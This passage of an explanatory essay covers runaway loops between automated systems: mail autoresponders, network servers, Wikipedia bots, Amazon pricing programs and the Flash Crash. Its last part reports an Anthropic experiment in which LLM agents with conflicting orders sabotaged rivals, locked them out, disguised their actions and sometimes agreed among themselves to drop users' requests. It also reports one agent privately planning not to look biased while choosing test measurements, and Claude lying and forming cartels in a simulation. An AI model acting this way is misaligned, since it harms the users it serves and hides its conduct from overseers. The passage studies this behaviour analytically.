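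The second defence uses the return address. Every email has an envelope, a set of addresses that servers use to deliver it, separate from the From and To lines that people see. The envelope includes a return address for bounces. Moore allows a responder to leave this address empty and forbids other responders to answer a message that has an empty one. Since Ana's and Ben's programs should send their notices to the return address, an empty one gives them nowhere to reply. An empty return address also prevents a bounce if the notice cannot be delivered.

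This fails if the other program takes the reply address from somewhere else, such as the From line. The software company Axway warns its customers about loops with servers that do this. Bill Royds complained on the security mailing list Bugtraq that many older servers refused messages with an empty return address and sent a notice to report the refusal. To get their mail accepted, some administrators filled in a real address such as "postmaster", which made loops more likely again.

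In Ana and Ben's loop, no quantity decreases with every message. Bernstein designed his mail server software, qmail, so that one would. He arranged messages in a fixed order, with normal messages first, then bounces, then reports of undeliverable bounces. Within each class, messages with more hops come later.

Every message that qmail sends automatically comes later in this order than the message that caused it. A failed normal message produces a bounce, and a failed bounce produces a report to the local administrator, but a failed report produces nothing. An absence notice counts as a bounce, so it can't set off another notice. With a limit on the number of hops, every chain of messages has to end, as long as all the programs in the chain follow the order. Ana's program breaks the order by answering a normal message with another normal message, which puts the exchange back at the start.

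### Limits on replying

Moore also recommends that an absence program send the same notice to the same person no more than once in seven days. Unlike the mark, this limit works even if the other program follows no rules. If Ana's program follows the limit, it sends Ben one notice, Ben's program answers, and Ana's program doesn't reply. The exchange ends after three messages, including Ben's original question, instead of 40,000.

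The rule doesn't suit a help desk, whose customers may have good reason to write several times a day. Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, instead accepts 20 emails an hour from any one sender, sets the next 20 aside and rejects the rest. Both rules depend on recognising the sender, so they fail if the other system writes from a new address each time. Zendesk acknowledges this weakness in its own rule.

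A slow loop can also stay below such a limit. One message every three minutes is 20 an hour, so a loop at that pace could open 480 tickets a day without exceeding it. A stricter limit would catch more loops but also block more real customers. Atlassian's *How to solve Jira Service Management mail loops* is a guide for administrators dealing with blocked customers, whose emails no longer create requests because the software has classed them as a potential loop.

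Moore's separate rule for mailing lists is that an absence program should answer only if the message lists its owner's address as a recipient. A message to a list normally names the list rather than its members, so Ana's program would ignore the question that started the loop among 500 people. The rule relies on headers that other software writes, and it doesn't stop loops between two people who write to each other directly, because each notice names its recipient. Moore reports that the rule works well in practice.

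Moore's rule that a response should normally have only one recipient is meant to keep traffic from growing. In the earlier example of five absent colleagues whose programs replied to all, traffic quadrupled every round. If each program answered only the sender, the first email would cause four notices, the sender's program would answer each of them, and traffic would stay at four messages a round. The result would be four loops like Ana and Ben's, which another rule would still have to end. The limit also fails if the single recipient is a mailing list, which copies the notice to everyone. Moore therefore tells absence programs to ignore the Reply-To line, where people often put a list's address for human readers.

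### Counting hops

The mail transport standard has its own defence against loops. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2024), a draft revision of the standard, requires servers to add a Received line to a message's header when they pass it on. A server can count these lines and refuse a message that has too many. This stops a single message from circulating forever among servers or forwarding addresses, even if none of them recognises it.

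The limit has to be high enough for ordinary mail, and Bernstein notes that some legitimate messages have 20 or more Received lines. The mail program sendmail typically refused messages with more than 25, while his own qmail allowed 100. With his three forwarding accounts, a limit of 25 would still permit about 34 million bounces, and each extra hop doubles the number. He calls counting a last resort because a loop can do almost as much harm before it reaches the limit as it would with no limit at all.

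Bernstein preferred a more specific mark for forwarding. Each forwarding address or mailing list adds a Delivered-To line with its own address, and refuses any message that already has a Delivered-To line with that address. If at least two of the three accounts do this, the message bounces only a few times. If just one does, the other two still forward to each other until they reach the hop limit, and the total falls to a few hundred. Crocker's 2022 document, an experimental internet specification, describes the same header twenty-five years after Bernstein's account.

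Both defences fail if a server removes the Received lines. Cisco, whose email security product halts a message at 100 Received lines, lists their removal as a common cause of runaway loops. Administrators may remove them because they can reveal the names of computers inside an organisation. Newcastle University's *Mail loop detection* describes a similar weakness in its mailing-list software, which marks outgoing messages with the list's name and silently discards any that come back. The check fails if another system erases the mark. It can also discard messages sent on purpose, such as an old list message that a member forwards back to the list.

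Neither count helps much against responders and bounces, because each reply is a new message with a new header. An administrator raises this problem in *Detect mail loops in mimedefang ?* (Suter, 2005). Suter replies that some loops may be undetectable in theory, but that sendmail's hop limit is enough in practice. His answer is reasonable for messages that servers pass around unchanged, but too optimistic for the bounces between Exchange and the Unix computer, which continued because each bounce had a new identification number and so counted as a new message.

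Bernstein concluded that "the war on mail loops can never be won", because other people's servers can defeat any method. Still, a responder that marks its notices, checks for marks and limits repeats to one sender will stop after a few messages in most encounters. Its owner can set all of that up without anyone else's help, but can't make the next program keep the headers or use the same address twice.

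### Servers that answer errors with errors

The same fault occurs between network servers that exchange single packets instead of emails. On 8 February 1996, the CERT Coordination Center, which collects and publishes computer security alerts, warned in *CERT Advisory CA-96.01* that attackers were creating "packet storms" within one computer or between two. It singled out two simple services, echo and chargen. Echo returns whatever it receives, and chargen answers any packet with a string of characters. If a packet from one reaches the other, each answer prompts another. CERT advised administrators to turn off services they did not need and to block them at the edge of the network.

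Turning off echo and chargen removed two well-known examples, but other servers can form the same kind of loop by exchanging error messages. In March 2024, *Loop DoS*, from the German security research centre CISPA, reported that about 300,000 internet computers were vulnerable to such loops. DoS stands for denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable by overloading it. An attacker needs only one packet with a forged sender address to start two servers answering each other, and then can't stop them. The researchers knew of no attack that had used the method.

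The affected services included DNS (which looks up internet addresses), NTP (which synchronises computers' clocks) and TFTP. The TFTP loops occurred when pairs of faulty servers answered each other's error messages with more error messages, a different problem from the doubled packets of the sorcerer's apprentice bug.

In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) learned how each server responds to different messages, because testing all of the roughly 45 billion possible pairs of 300,000 servers would have been impractical. They combined the results into a graph of which response leads to which, and searched it for cycles. A cycle identifies servers that could keep triggering replies from each other, including pairs that have never exchanged a packet. The search found about 296,000 vulnerable servers and billions of pairs that could loop.

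Network packets have a limit similar to the count of Received lines. Each packet carries an allowance of hops, and the network discards the packet when the allowance runs out. CISPA points out that this doesn't stop the loops, because they arise between programs and not in the routing of a packet. Every error message is a new packet with a full allowance, just as every absence notice is a new email. But a server that discards a malformed error message without answering ends the exchange, whatever the other server does.

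## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Thousands of programs, called bots, have edited Wikipedia. They undo vandalism, correct spelling, label pages that need work and keep links up to date. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) puts the bots' share of all edits in 2014 at about 15%, although bots usually make up less than 0.1% of editors. In some small language editions, they make more than half of the edits.

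Wikipedia keeps a public record of every change, with its author and time, so researchers can search for correction loops that ran years ago. Two teams published such searches in 2017. The first reported that bots had been undoing one another's work for years. The second examined what the bots were doing and concluded that nearly all of it was routine maintenance.

### How a bot gets approval

The English Wikipedia's bot policy makes the person who runs a bot responsible for everything it does. The operator must give the bot its own account, answer complaints and repair any damage. Before the bot may edit articles, the operator must file a public request describing its task. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, considers whether the task is harmless and useful and whether other editors support it. The group usually allows a short supervised trial before approving a task. Approval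 covers only that task. The customary speed limit is 20 edits a minute. Many other language editions have similar procedures.

This process is better at catching problems with a single bot than conflicts between two. Reviewers look at one task at a time, and a short trial is unlikely to reveal a clash with another bot that visits the same pages once a month. After approval, Wikipedia's software normally hides a bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so fewer people see them.

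### Two bots on one page

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a clear example of a correction loop. The source text of a Wikipedia link can contain both the name of the target page and the words to display. If the two are identical, the second is redundant, and readers see the same link with or without it. A bot called FrescoBot removed the redundant text, but another bot, Mathbot, always wrote both when it updated its alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics.

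FrescoBot checked the lists every month or two and shortened the links. Mathbot updated its lists daily, so it soon restored the long form and then had nothing to correct until FrescoBot came back. The exchange lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts (edits that restore a page to an earlier version), or about one round every six weeks. Ana's and Ben's mail programs would exchange 41 notices in about 20 minutes.

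Running Mathbot every hour would have added hardly any reverts, because it would still have had to wait for the slower bot, FrescoBot, to edit the page again. As with the two currency scripts, there was no version of the page that both programs would leave unchanged. Neither bot escalated when the other reverted it, unlike the LLM agents in Anthropic's experiment that shut down one another's processes.

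Under the current policy, bots should not usually make edits that change nothing visible. Anyone who objects to such an edit should contact the bot's operator and not revert it if it is otherwise acceptable. Either rule could have prevented this loop, although the policy allows exceptions when editors agree on them.

### The first study

Tsvetkova and colleagues measured conflict by counting reverts. They collected every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010, with some data running into 2011. For each version of each page, they computed a hash, a short code that identifies its text. Two matching hashes meant that someone had restored an earlier version, which they counted as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after the restored version. They identified 1,549 bots and treated bots with the same owner as one.

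On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times. Bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

As the researchers pointed out, these averages make the bots seem to conflict more than they did. Bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller proportion of those edits are reverts. The difference between the Portuguese and German editions also disappears when we adjust for how much the bots edit. For a bot that ran throughout the decade, 105 reverts would be less than one a month.

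Successive reverts by a pair of bots were typically a month apart, while those by a pair of people were typically two minutes, a day or a year apart. The researchers attributed the difference to bots working through articles systematically and having limits on their editing speed, while people can watch a few articles and react at once. Bots also took turns reverting each other more evenly, whereas one person often reverted another repeatedly without any response.

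Most of the apparent disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. At the time, each language's article about Estonia contained its own list of links to the articles about Estonia in other languages. The researchers suggested that slightly different naming rules in each language might explain the reverts. The same bots were involved in the reverts across language editions, as were many of the same articles, including those on Estonia, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

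"Even Good Bots Fight" concluded that well-meaning bots "may end up in continuous disagreement" and waste resources. It also noted that these disagreements were a small part of what the bots did, that Wikipedia's bots might not be representative of bots elsewhere, and that the observed conflict had probably ended in 2013.

Press coverage was less cautious. In *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), a newsletter of research reviews, Halfaker objected that the researchers had never checked whether reverts between bots meant the same thing as reverts between people. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, had told reporters that the main cause was a lack of central supervision, but Halfaker pointed out that English Wikipedia and many other editions had groups for that purpose.

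### Reverts without a conflict

In media interviews, Yasseri and his co-authors had cited two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, as an example of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker traced the two bots' edits on a page about relations between Japan and the United States.

When someone renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new title. If someone renames the article again, the first redirect leads to a second one. Bots fix these double redirects by pointing the oldest title straight at the current article. This is what happened to the oldest title in the Japan case:

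| Date | Change made by a person | Resulting change to the oldest title |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a dash | The title became a redirect to the version with a dash |
| February 2009 | Added spaces around the dash | Xqbot pointed the redirect to the version with spaces |
| September 2009 | Removed the spaces | DarknessBot pointed the redirect to the version without spaces |

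The last edit restored the page to its July 2008 text, so by the usual measure DarknessBot reverted Xqbot. DarknessBot made 24 similar reverts within minutes on other redirects to the same article. But both bots ran the same code, and each would have made the other's edit if it had reached the page first. The people who renamed the article may have disagreed about punctuation, or the style guide may have changed in between.

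Both bots were responding to people renaming the article, not to each other's edits. If the renaming had stopped, both would have left the redirect alone, so the loop gain was zero. The list of edits shows only that one bot changed a page and another changed it back. To distinguish this from a real loop, a researcher has to know what triggered each edit, and here the renames were in the history of a different page.

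This also helps explain why the reverts between bots in the first study were so evenly balanced. Tsvetkova and colleagues tracked reverts between each pair of bots across a whole language edition, not page by page. If two bots repair redirects on thousands of pages and either is equally likely to reach a page first, each will undo the other's old edits about equally often. The pair will seem to trade reverts for years, even if no page has more than one revert between them.

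The largest such case was Addbot, which reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that supports Wikipedia. The other bots had spent years adding and updating lists of links to the same article in other languages. These lists became redundant when Wikidata, a new central database, began supplying the links. Addbot checked that Wikidata had an article's links and then deleted the old list. If the last change to the article had been a bot adding those links, deleting them restored the previous text exactly, which counts as a revert.

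Shoreland had requested approval on 14 February, and the Bot Approvals Group granted it within two days. He also obtained approval from other language editions and kept a public page showing where the bot would run. Addbot finished the job without major objections. The work of the people who built the earlier bots had been useful but was no longer needed.

Some bots have to undo each other's edits as part of their normal work. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. The time between these two edits peaks at 7 and 30 days, the most common lengths for a lock. On the page where people and bots report vandals to administrators, one bot adds reports and another clears those an administrator has dealt with. That page alone accounted for 54,946 reverts between bots.

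### How many of the reverts were fights

Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions, covering 2001 to 2016. Of these, 561,936 were in articles. They counted how often the same two bots had reverted each other on the same article:

| Reverts by the pair on one article | Total reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no answer | 528,104 | 93.9% |
| Two | 25,528 | 4.5% |
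| More than two | 8,304 | 1.48% |

Only about 6% of the reverts show any sign of a loop, which requires at least one revert in response to another. The median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days, but 138 days on English Wikipedia.

The two researchers examined individual cases, then sorted the rest by their edit summaries, the short notes that operators program bots to leave with each edit. Repairing double redirects and maintaining links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. On the researchers' most cautious estimate, no more than 4% were real conflicts. A narrower count gave about 0.5%. It excluded the kinds of work they had judged harmless and included only reverts made within 180 days on pages where the same pair of bots had more than one revert.

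The 0.5% figure is probably too low. On English Wikipedia, the study had already classified about 3,400 of 244,793 reverts (1.39%) as parts of fights, but only 1,722 of those met the narrower conditions used for the 0.5% figure. The study also left out about 16,500 repeated reverts of links between languages, treating them as upkeep, although Tsvetkova and colleagues had found most of the disagreement in this kind of work. Even if all 16,500 were real conflicts, including them would raise the figure to only about 3.5%.

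Both studies could also miss real loops, because their method detects a revert only if the whole page returns to an earlier text. Suppose two bots disagree about one link, each visits once a month, and someone corrects a sentence elsewhere on the page between their visits. The next bot's edit then produces a page that matches no earlier version, so neither study would count it as a revert. Slow loops on busy pages are therefore the hardest to detect. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that detecting partial reverts might reveal more conflicts and give different proportions.

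Geiger and Halfaker also relied on edit summaries to sort the reverts. These can be wrong when a bot malfunctions, so they compared random samples with the actual changes. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it. Their experience helped them interpret the records, though it may also have made them more sympathetic to Wikipedia's way of managing bots. They published their data and code so that others could check the results.

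### The real edit wars

The most intense war in the replication took place in July 2016. A bot called CyberBot II was supposed to find references with dead web links and add links to archived copies. Because of a bug, it sometimes deleted part of a reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II deleted it again.

The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. The longest exchange was on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic and lasted four days. Geiger and Halfaker describe it as 41 reverts in one place and as 41 reverts by each bot in another, so the bots made a revert every hour or two. Throughout, CyberBot II posted edit summaries stating that it was rescuing sources. Several people complained to its operator, who switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

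One part of this loop was plainly faulty, but AnomieBOT worked correctly. If AnomieBOT had given up after a few attempts, the exchange would have ended sooner. However, the articles would have kept their broken references, and the repeated edits that drew attention to the bug would have stopped.

Another edit war arose between two bots that were both following their instructions. In August 2009, editors decided to move articles about Super NES video games into a category with a longer name. An administrator instructed one bot, Cydebot, to move them, but forgot to remove an old redirect from the longer name to the shorter one. A second bot, RussBot, followed that redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot then reversed RussBot's changes. RussBot's operator noticed, removed the redirect and suggested a change to Cydebot to prevent a repeat.

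The edit war between Mathbot and FrescoBot, which wrote links in different ways, is the best example of a loop in which neither bot was faulty, since the links worked either way. Nobody noticed the problem for more than two years, but it was easy to fix once someone raised it on a discussion page. The two operators didn't really disagree about how the links should look.

Mathbot was also involved in a harder case. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which give the different meanings of a term. English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, so other bots replaced them, and Mathbot restored them when it next updated the lists. Mathbot's operator argued that mathematicians on Wikipedia used the links to coordinate their work and that the other bots should make an exception. The operators of those bots wanted the lists moved out of the encyclopedia proper. After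 two months and 17,500 words of debate among dozens of people, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematicians.

People ended all four wars, and none of the bots had a rule to stop after repeated reverts. Other editors had already noticed and resolved every war that Geiger and Halfaker found in their data. This is some evidence that Wikipedia's supervision works, although the wars that are easiest for researchers to find may also be the easiest for editors to notice.

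The first study was therefore right that bots can undo each other's work for years, but wrong to treat its revert counts as a measure of how often they fight. The month-long gap it reported mostly reflects maintenance. In the wars the replication identified, reverts typically came between a minute and a day after the edit they undid. Even the fastest wars were slow compared with a mail loop, and each was limited to the pages that both bots edited. Searching the records only for pairs of bots with a long history of reverts would turn up mostly redirect repairs and outdated links.

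### After the move to Wikidata

Before 2013, a topic with articles in 100 languages needed 100 lists of 99 links, or 9,900 links. Renaming one article made 99 lists out of date, and bots had to correct them all. Wikidata replaced these with one shared list per topic, so a new title now needs only one correction. This removed most of the work that had led bots to revert each other, without changing how they handled conflicting edits.

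A proposal in Wikipedia's Wikidata interwiki RFC, a public request for comments, opposed edits that only deleted the old lists of links, because there would be over four million such edits and readers would see no difference. Addbot deleted the lists anyway. In April 2013, another operator filed *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18*, a request to remove links that Addbot might have left behind. Under the current policy, bots should add such links on Wikidata and may delete them from an English article only if Wikidata already has them.

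The number of reverts between bots peaked in 2013, largely because of this clean-up, and then fell. On Chinese Wikipedia, reverts in articles fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. On English Wikipedia, they fell from 99,694 to 13,245, about the same as in 2010. Links between languages had caused almost all the reverts on Chinese Wikipedia but only about half of those on English Wikipedia, where people kept renaming articles and bots kept repairing the redirects.

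Researchers from the first study have since described its findings in different ways. In June 2017, before the replication appeared, Luciano Floridi argued in *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017) that even good mechanisms need rules that promote collaboration. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) cited the replication and largely accepted its interpretation, writing that long series of reverts between bots rarely indicate a direct conflict of opinion and usually reflect routine maintenance or disagreements between the bots' owners.

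Yet in a book chapter from the same year, *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, Yasseri (2024) repeated the original account without citing the replication. He wrote that pairs of bots had reverted each other for years without anyone noticing or intervening, and attributed the reverts to conflicting guidelines. He also presented the roughly sevenfold difference in average reverts between Portuguese and German Wikipedia as a sign that a bot's surroundings shape its behaviour. But the 2017 study had found that this difference disappeared once it adjusted for how much the bots edited.

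A smaller 2021 study, Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, weakly supports the replication. It examined samples of edits that four busy bots made on English Wikipedia during three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflicts between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves while updating lists and tables, and AnomieBOT's edits were often undone along with a person's. But the study counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so it could easily have missed a loop like the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

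The same limit hid part of a malfunction that they found. A bot called RonBot wrongly labelled many footballers as having no listed position, and people reported it. Its operator later used the bot to remove the labels, but most of those corrections came more than a day after the mistakes and so did not count as reverts. The nearest thing to an edit war in their sample was between a bot called Cyberbot I and several people, who kept undoing each other's changes to a template. It ended after six edits, when one of the people moved the page to a place where the bot would not change it.

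## Escalation: prices, trades and agents with conflicting orders

Wikipedia's bots could undo each other's edits for years without doing much harm. An escalation loop soon grows large enough for somebody to notice or hits a limit that stops it, but it can do a lot of damage first. Pricing and trading programs have both produced such loops. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers deliberately started one by giving LLM agents conflicting orders.

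### A $23.7 million book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a second copy of *The Making of a Fly* by Peter Lawrence, which was out of print. Sellers offered 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he watched the prices of the two new copies until he worked out the rule behind each.

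The two sellers called themselves profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of almost 27%. At one round a day, prices double in about three days and grow tenfold in less than ten. Starting from the first prices the laboratory saw, the two rules give these results:

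| Round | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.730 million | $2.198 million |
| 1 | $2.194 million | $2.788 million |
| 2 | $2.783 million | $3.537 million |
| 5 | $5.681 million | $7.218 million |
| 10 | $18.652 million | $23.699 million |

Eisen is the only source for most of this, since The Register (2011) and other outlets took the story from his blog, but the arithmetic supports his account. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's first price as $2,198,177.95. Multiplying that by both factors ten times gives $23,698,697, about $40 more than the actual peak on 18 April, and rounding in the factors can account for the difference.

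Each rule made sense for a seller who expected the other price to stay the same. The owner of profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other, such as $9.98 against a rival's $10.00. Eisen guesses that bordeebook charged more than its competitor because it didn't have a copy. It had a long record of good customer ratings, so some buyers might have paid extra for a seller they trusted, and bordeebook could then have bought profnath's copy and sent it on. With profnath's copy at $100, bordeebook would charge $127.06, leaving $27.06 for postage, fees and profit.

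Like the two currency scripts, the programs couldn't settle, because no pair of prices satisfied both rules. Given profnath's small discount, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have made the prices climb. If both sellers had instead undercut each other by 0.17%, prices would have fallen, but would have taken about 200 rounds to halve.

The loop gain was one, so the number of price changes stayed at about two a day. The changes grew larger, but this was easy to miss at first. If profnath's copy had started at about $106, it would have cost around $560 after a week, a steep but believable price for a rare textbook, and more than $1.7 million after about six weeks.

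On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.2706 times as much. So bordeebook's program was still applying its rule. If profnath's had been too, its next price would have been $134.74 and the climb would have started again. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A check in just one of them would have limited both prices. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254.

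### The Flash Crash

The booksellers' programs took a day per round, while trading programs can react in a fraction of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US trading in shares and futures respectively, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

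They traced the start of the crash to the market in E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a busy market, a seller with such a small share of the trading shouldn't move the price much. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

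Trading can be heavy even when there are few willing buyers. Many of the fund's first contracts probably went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. These firms built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which gave the other traders still more contracts to pass on.

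A simplified calculation shows when a 9% rule like this could run away. Suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* more times within the minute. Each sale then adds 1 + *k* contracts to that minute's volume, and the program sells 0.09 × (1 + *k*) more contracts in the next minute. If *k* is below about 10, the extra selling dies out. If *k* is higher, the selling grows until the program has sold all 75,000 contracts. The real market had many other sources of volume, so this calculation does not measure how strong the feedback was that day.

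In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading in that time, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Many of these trades were with one another, a pattern the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price fell by 1.7% in those seconds.

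At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard acts when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the price too far. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. The pause gave buyers time to come back. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

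The pause broke the loop without changing any of the programs in it. The fund's program ran until about 2:51. It sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts at more than twice its earlier average rate, but prices still rose, evidently because there were now enough buyers.

Safeguards at individual firms worked less well. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a large price move so staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but every firm that stopped also withdrew its offers to buy. For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders at absurd prices, which some firms post because they must always quote a price. Trades went through at one cent and at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

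The cause of the crash is still in dispute. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the fund's sale as a genuine hedge that made up less than 9% of trading while it ran. But a program that targets 9% of volume will stay near that share however much it sells, so the figure doesn't show that the sale was harmless. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous and buyers were already scarce. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that these traders held too few contracts to cause or prevent the crash, but that their rapid resales sped up the fund's program. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers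 and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price and would undermine Kyle's explanation. However, Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the program's orders were for immediate sale.

### Three agents and one backend

A pricing program can only change a price, and the fund's program could only sell contracts. An LLM agent that controls a computer can respond in many more ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when researchers gave three such agents conflicting orders.

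Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. A fourth machine held an application's backend, its server-side code, written in Python. The researchers told one agent to migrate it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. They didn't tell any agent about the others. They observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

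Ordinary work is enough to start a conflict. Suppose the Rust agent puts its version into service and the Go agent, as instructed, replaces it. The Rust agent hasn't been told about another agent with a different assignment. It restores its version, but a few minutes later the Go version is back. An ordinary fault probably wouldn't undo every repair in the same way, so the Rust agent has some reason to suspect an opponent. If it then blocks changes to its version, the Go agent faces an obstacle that another agent created on purpose. Each agent now has better evidence of hostility than it had at the start, partly because of its own countermeasures.

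Anthropic reports that all the models quickly assumed the others were impeding them on purpose. They began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work, and the sabotage became more aggressive as the runs went on. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised some of what they were doing. Some also wrote small programs that kept attacking a rival's work automatically. Such a program can keep attacking between the model's turns, so an agent that decides to stop also has to remove the program.

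The researchers sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. The remaining runs never settled. Passivity occurred in some runs, but the clearest differences between models were in the other three outcomes:

| Model | How the runs ended | When they ended |
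|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all | Dozens still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled, some by force and then by truce | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, some of them after one agent had first won by force | Mostly within two hours |

The agents often reached a truce by leaving messages in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. They apologised, removed their hostile programs, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

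The 98% figure, about 118 of the 120 runs, measures only how the conflicts ended. Agents running either Mythos model often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and may take forceful action sooner. A truce also needs the consent of all three agents, and in these runs all three were copies of one model. A Mythos 5 agent sharing the machine with two Opus 4.6 agents might not have reached a truce.

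A truce could also leave users worse off than they realised. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to build all three versions, test their performance and keep the fastest. The Rust agent proposed this partly because it expected to win, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself not to look as if it had picked the measurements to suit itself. The other two agents lost and gave up their assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post about the experiment, objects that the agents had agreed among themselves to drop two of the three users' requests. The backend could only be in one language, so two users had to be disappointed, but the choice of language belonged to the users. Truces in which the agents asked for a human avoided this problem.

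It isn't clear why Mythos 5 was so much more willing to make peace. A LessWrong post, also titled *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, asks whether the behaviour emerged by itself or whether Anthropic had trained the model to cooperate. Training can change how a model treats other agents. Anderson describes an earlier case in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training and some business training out of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is not a generally restrained model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8.

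The researchers designed the scenario to produce conflict by giving the agents incompatible orders, concealing them from one another and giving each enough control over the shared machine to shut the others out. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs a security company, calls conflict under such conditions "a foreseeable outcome". The experiment therefore can't show how often agents come into conflict in normal use. Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe that case or say how often it occurred. The results are more useful for comparing what different models do once a conflict has begun.

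### Many copies of one bad decision

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second, asking it to take a job. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

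An agent can gain by polling more often than its competitors. Suppose ten agents share a queue in which each free place goes to whichever agent asks next. If they all ask once a second, each gets a tenth of the places. If one starts asking 30 times a second, it makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places. Once all ten do so, each is back to a tenth, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. An agent that then slows down alone will lose most of its share.

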